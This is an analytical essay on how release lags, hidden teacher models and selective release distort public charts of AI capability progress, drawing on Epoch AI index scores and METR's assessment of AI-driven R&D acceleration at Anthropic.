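The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of public models doubles about every 3.6 months.

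Either rate can be used to convert a release lag into a gap in ability. The table is an illustration, based on the assumption that internal models improve as fast as public ones.

| Release lag | Hidden points on the index | Internal time horizon compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 9.3 | 4.7 times |

An eight-month lag before release, longer than OpenAI held GPT-4, would hide roughly the gain the public frontier made between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro seven months later. A six-week lag, about that of GPT-6 Astra, hides a smaller gain than the uncertainty in one model's score. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159 to 166. But a lag always lowers the public figure, so averaging over many models reduces the random error in their scores without correcting for the lag.

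Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a model three months ahead would reach about 48 hours, or 1.8 times as long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The ratio of 1.8 is more reliable than either figure in hours, because such an error would shift the horizons of internal and public models alike.

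The same ratio between time horizons can still represent a large or small difference in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so a hidden 1.8-fold difference in horizon represents a larger gap in capability now than it did when horizons were a few minutes long.

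METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 produced a direct measurement of the gap between an unreleased model and a released one. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. Model 4, an unreleased model that finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, and Claude Opus 5.5, already public, scored 174.5. If the two versions of the index are comparable, the 4.1-point gap equals three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, or less than two months if Anthropic is now improving twice as fast.

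### Late dates

Epoch AI's list has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview. The first model of that class on the list is Fable 5, which was released on 9 June and scored 162.5, half a point above the trend line. Anthropic's partners had been using the Preview, which was almost as capable, since 7 April, when the trend line was at 159.5. A score of 162.5 on that date would have been three points above the trend.

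Dating the model from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, would put its score 4.6 points above the line, just outside the range in which Epoch AI expects nine out of ten new frontier models to fall. The February version was weaker, so 4.6 points is an upper limit. Even the three points are about two and a half months of progress, but an analyst who dates models by release would conclude that nothing unusual had happened.

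The faster trend probably also began before September 2024. Epoch AI dates it from that month because of o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first public reasoning models. The Information had reported that OpenAI planned to use the project behind o1 to generate training data for Orion, and Orion had finished its first round of training by that September. If that report was right, the reasoning methods were already working inside OpenAI before any customer had access to them.

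### When a lag changes the slope

A constant lag moves the whole line to the right and leaves its slope alone. The slope changes only while the lag is growing or shrinking:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − months of lag added per month)

If the lag grows by four months within a year, it grows by a third of a month every month, and public models improve at two-thirds of the internal pace. In this invented example, a company's best internal model improves from 150 to 164 points over a year:

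| Lag at the start and end of the year | Best public score, start | Best public score, end | Public gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, 2 months | 147.7 | 161.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 months, 6 months | 147.7 | 157.0 | 9.3 |
| 6 months, 2 months | 143.0 | 161.7 | 18.7 |

If the lag grew to six months and then stayed there, public progress would return to 14 points a year. A chart of released models would show a slowdown followed by a recovery, even though the company's internal models had improved steadily.

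The few known lags suggest that public measures have so far overstated the pace of progress. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before its release in March 2023, and Astra for about six weeks before its release in September 2026. The lag shrank by about four and a half months over the 42 months between the two releases, which would make OpenAI's public progress look about a tenth faster than its internal progress. That estimate rests on two models, and the date for Astra is rough. If lags start to grow, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, public progress will look slower than internal progress.

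Unreleased models have already affected one important estimate of how fast AI is progressing. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date. With only the Preview to go on, a one-time jump was a reasonable explanation. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring later gains forward without lastingly speeding up progress. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the newer unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

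Missing models can distort the earlier period too. 新智元 lists the four unreleased models in METR's appendix, one from 2022 and three that finished training between July and October 2026, so Claude 3.5 Opus seems to be absent from the baseline. If it was much better than the Sonnet models, Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the baseline shows and the later acceleration was smaller. But the evidence suggests it was only slightly better, in which case leaving it out hardly matters.

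METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Scale or better methods

Suppose a developer trains a large model with ten times the compute of its old one, and the new model scores 10 points higher. The developer keeps it as a teacher and releases a student that scores 7 points higher than the old model and took no more compute to train. An analyst who counts only the student's compute would see a 7-point gain with no increase in compute, and would miss the extra compute used to train the teacher.

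| Compute counted | Compared with the old model | Gain | What an analyst would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1 times | 7 points | Better methods produced the whole gain |
| Teacher only | 10 times | 10 points | Ten times the compute brings 10 points |
| Teacher and student | 11 times | 7 points | Eleven times the compute brings 7 points |
| Student and a fifth of the teacher | 3 times | 7 points | Three times the compute brings 7 points |

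The last row is for a teacher that trains five students. Outsiders usually have only the figures in the first row. If ten times the compute raises a score by 10 points, a 7-point gain is equivalent to about five times the compute, so outsiders would report that training methods had become five times as efficient in one generation. This is partly true, because distillation is a training method and the developer's data may also have improved. But if better data alone would have raised the student's score by 2 points, the other 5 came from the teacher, and the developer used compute to get them.

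Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index and the older Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0, but the intervals around the scores overlap, so the 4-point gain is uncertain. If the older model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as the small Llama 3 did, it took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixteen times as much as Maverick. Comparing only these two models would suggest a large gain in efficiency because it leaves out Behemoth, the model that taught Maverick. Including Behemoth brings the newer model's total to about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.5 times as much as the older model took.

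OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5's 137.6, at a small fraction of the price. If GPT-4.5 helped to train it, which OpenAI has not confirmed, some of the larger run's gains are publicly recorded as gains from a smaller one. The October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 4.3 points, equal to more than eight months of progress for models without reasoning training. It is unclear whether better methods explain all of that gain, because the dispute over the model's teacher is unsettled.

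Even if no company used teacher models, it would be hard to identify what caused a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that several things that could have sped up progress changed at about the same time in 2024. One of the four measures of ability it examined showed no acceleration.

### What compute records leave out

Epoch AI's training compute figures for a student model leave out the compute used to train its teacher and the compute the teacher used to generate data for the student. These omissions also apply to its estimate that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, one of the figures people use to judge whether larger training runs still matter.

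European law counts somewhat more compute. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on calculating this total also include it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The recital mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates it, which can take far more compute. Pretraining DeepSeek-R1's base model, for example, took roughly six thousand times as much compute as generating the examples for its students. A total that includes the compute for generating the examples but not for training the teacher is therefore almost the same as one that leaves out the teacher entirely.

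Codistillation leaves even less compute to count toward the legal threshold. Maverick's own pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's text would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put Maverick over the threshold if the rule treats a teacher's probabilities like text it generates. Because Meta reused most of Behemoth's earlier predictions, it had far less extra compute to report for much the same benefit.

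A more informative record would list a student model's own compute, the compute used to run its teacher for the student's training, the teacher's training compute, and the number of students the teacher had. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot fill in the last two entries.

### Whether public trends understate the returns to scale

The return to scale is the gain in ability from more training compute. Public measures make it look smaller than it is when they leave out unreleased teachers or date models too late. Selective release makes it look larger, because companies are more likely to release a large model that turned out well.

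Suppose four developers each train a model with ten times their previous compute, and the models gain 12, 9, 3 and 0 points on a benchmark. The average gain is 6. If the developers release only models that gain at least 8 points, the public sees an average gain of 10.5 and overestimates the return to compute by 75%. Whether public trends overstate or understate that return depends on how much the unreleased models gained.

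Most evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that the largest models were disappointing. Journalists reported that Orion, Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and a new Gemini model had fallen short of their developers' hopes. Only Orion clearly reached customers, as GPT-4.5. Understanding AI argued that Anthropic would have sold Opus at a high price if it had been dramatically better. No one has given a good answer to this argument, and no later evidence about Opus or Behemoth has weakened it. If the unreleased models were worse than GPT-4.5, then GPT-4.5 gives too favourable a picture of what a typical large run produced in those years.

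Yet a failed run is weak evidence about scale if the developer made mistakes along the way, as Meta may have done with Behemoth.

Even GPT-4.5, which outsiders could test, looks like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. It is 2.1 points above Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training and 6.2 points below the trend for reasoning models. Dating it to September 2024, when Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI had finished the first round of training, would put it 5 points above the first trend. That overstates its lead, because OpenAI kept training it for months, but a date somewhat before its release would still increase the lead. Part of GPT-4.5's poor reputation therefore came from its late release.

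Some public results also favor scale. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google spent less than 5% as much compute on the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pretraining. The model had the highest score on Epoch AI's index at its release in March 2025. If their unsourced figure is right, most of the compute behind a leading reasoning model went into pretraining, though a small amount of reasoning training may have produced a large share of the gain.

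In 2026 the hidden models look much more like successes. The Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model solved a famous problem, and Model 4 scored higher than any public Claude model that 新智元 compared it with. These cases show that public charts understate what companies can do. They are weaker evidence about scale, because no company has published the compute behind any of these models. METR, the one outside group with access to Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration, though compute may still have contributed at its usual rate.

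Behemoth is the best-documented example of a larger training run with benefits that public measures miss, even though Meta judged the model a poor product. If Behemoth improved Maverick, as Meta said, some of Maverick's performance came from compute that public figures for Maverick leave out. No measurement of the improvement has been published, so the case supports the claim that larger unreleased models have hidden benefits but doesn't show how large those benefits are.

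The gap may also be too small to matter for most purposes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went on general sale 13 days after its announcement, and DeepSeek released R1 at the same time as its student models. A six-week lag puts a chart less than two points behind on the index, and competition gives companies a reason not to wait much longer than that.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) points to a far larger error in the opposite direction. He compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Staff at these companies can often use models before customers can, so access to unreleased models has not closed that gap.

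Naam's comparison also has a problem, because real work comes with vague instructions and often has no clear test of success. It measures how well benchmarks predict usefulness and does not show that the internal and public models are equally good. For forecasting AI's effect on office work, Naam's factor of 33 matters more than a hidden factor of 1.8, but for predicting when a model will first be able to break into a computer network, six weeks may matter a great deal.

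### Estimating size from price, speed and knowledge

Outsiders can try to recover some of the missing information by estimating a model's size, usually starting from its price and speed. In 2024, Erdil combined the two to estimate the size of GPT-4o to within a factor of about two.

Price and speed can be misleading clues to a model's size. Anthropic now sells the same model, Claude Fable 5.2, at two speeds. It costs $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 in fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. The higher price is for a different use of the chips. Someone who mistook the two modes for separate models and assumed that price was proportional to size would conclude that the fast one was twice as large. Judging by speed, they would conclude that it was less than half as large.

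Comparing successive models is just as risky. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. Anthropic could have done this with a smaller model, newer chips or better software for running the same model.

Recall of obscure facts is a better clue to a model's size, because small models tend to lack it. Estimating size this way requires models of known size for comparison. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, answered 10.0% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, and GPT-4o, with perhaps 200 billion, answered 38.2%, a gain of about 32 points for each tenfold increase in size. GPT-4.5, with perhaps 5 trillion parameters, reached 62.5%, a gain of only 17 points per tenfold increase from GPT-4o. The gain per tenfold increase therefore changes with size, and two of these three sizes are outside guesses.

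DeepSeek-R1 can be used to test this method because its size is public. It answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, which would imply about 110 billion parameters on the line between Gemma and GPT-4o. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so the estimate is about one-sixth of the total and three times the number used per token. Scores also depend on factors other than size, since companies train on different text and some models lower their scores by declining to answer when they are unsure.

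None of these methods can measure an unreleased teacher, but they could still show that a company had returned to selling larger models. A sudden improvement in its models' knowledge of obscure facts would be better evidence of that than a rise in price.

### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator that works with a developer can learn about a model before the public does. METR (2026) describes one such case, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

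METR (2026) dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, which implies a release lag of at least 47 days, although METR tested an early version and Anthropic may have continued training it. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, so a test like this is at best partly independent.

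METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further. According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens for the work.

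The most useful information for correcting a public chart is the date each model became available to most employees. An analyst can use it to include models that never went on sale in the same timeline as the others. But if the older models on a chart carry release dates and the newest carry dates of internal use, the line becomes steeper at the end even when progress is steady. At a rate of 14 points a year, a six-week difference between the two dates amounts to 1.6 points.

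Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

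METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in progress by October 2026, while other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If progress speeds up again, a six-week lag will hide more of it than it does now.

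Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help its competitors speed up. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much training methods have improved, which outsiders would need to separate the effects of scale and method at Anthropic.

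Anthropic's public statements could also differ from its private ones. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was narrowly accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

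The assessment itself had other limits. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models at the time, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Those scores come from benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated, which makes further gains harder to measure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

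METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but its estimate of acceleration covers only Anthropic. METR needs the companies' consent for future access, and it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could make them less willing to give it.
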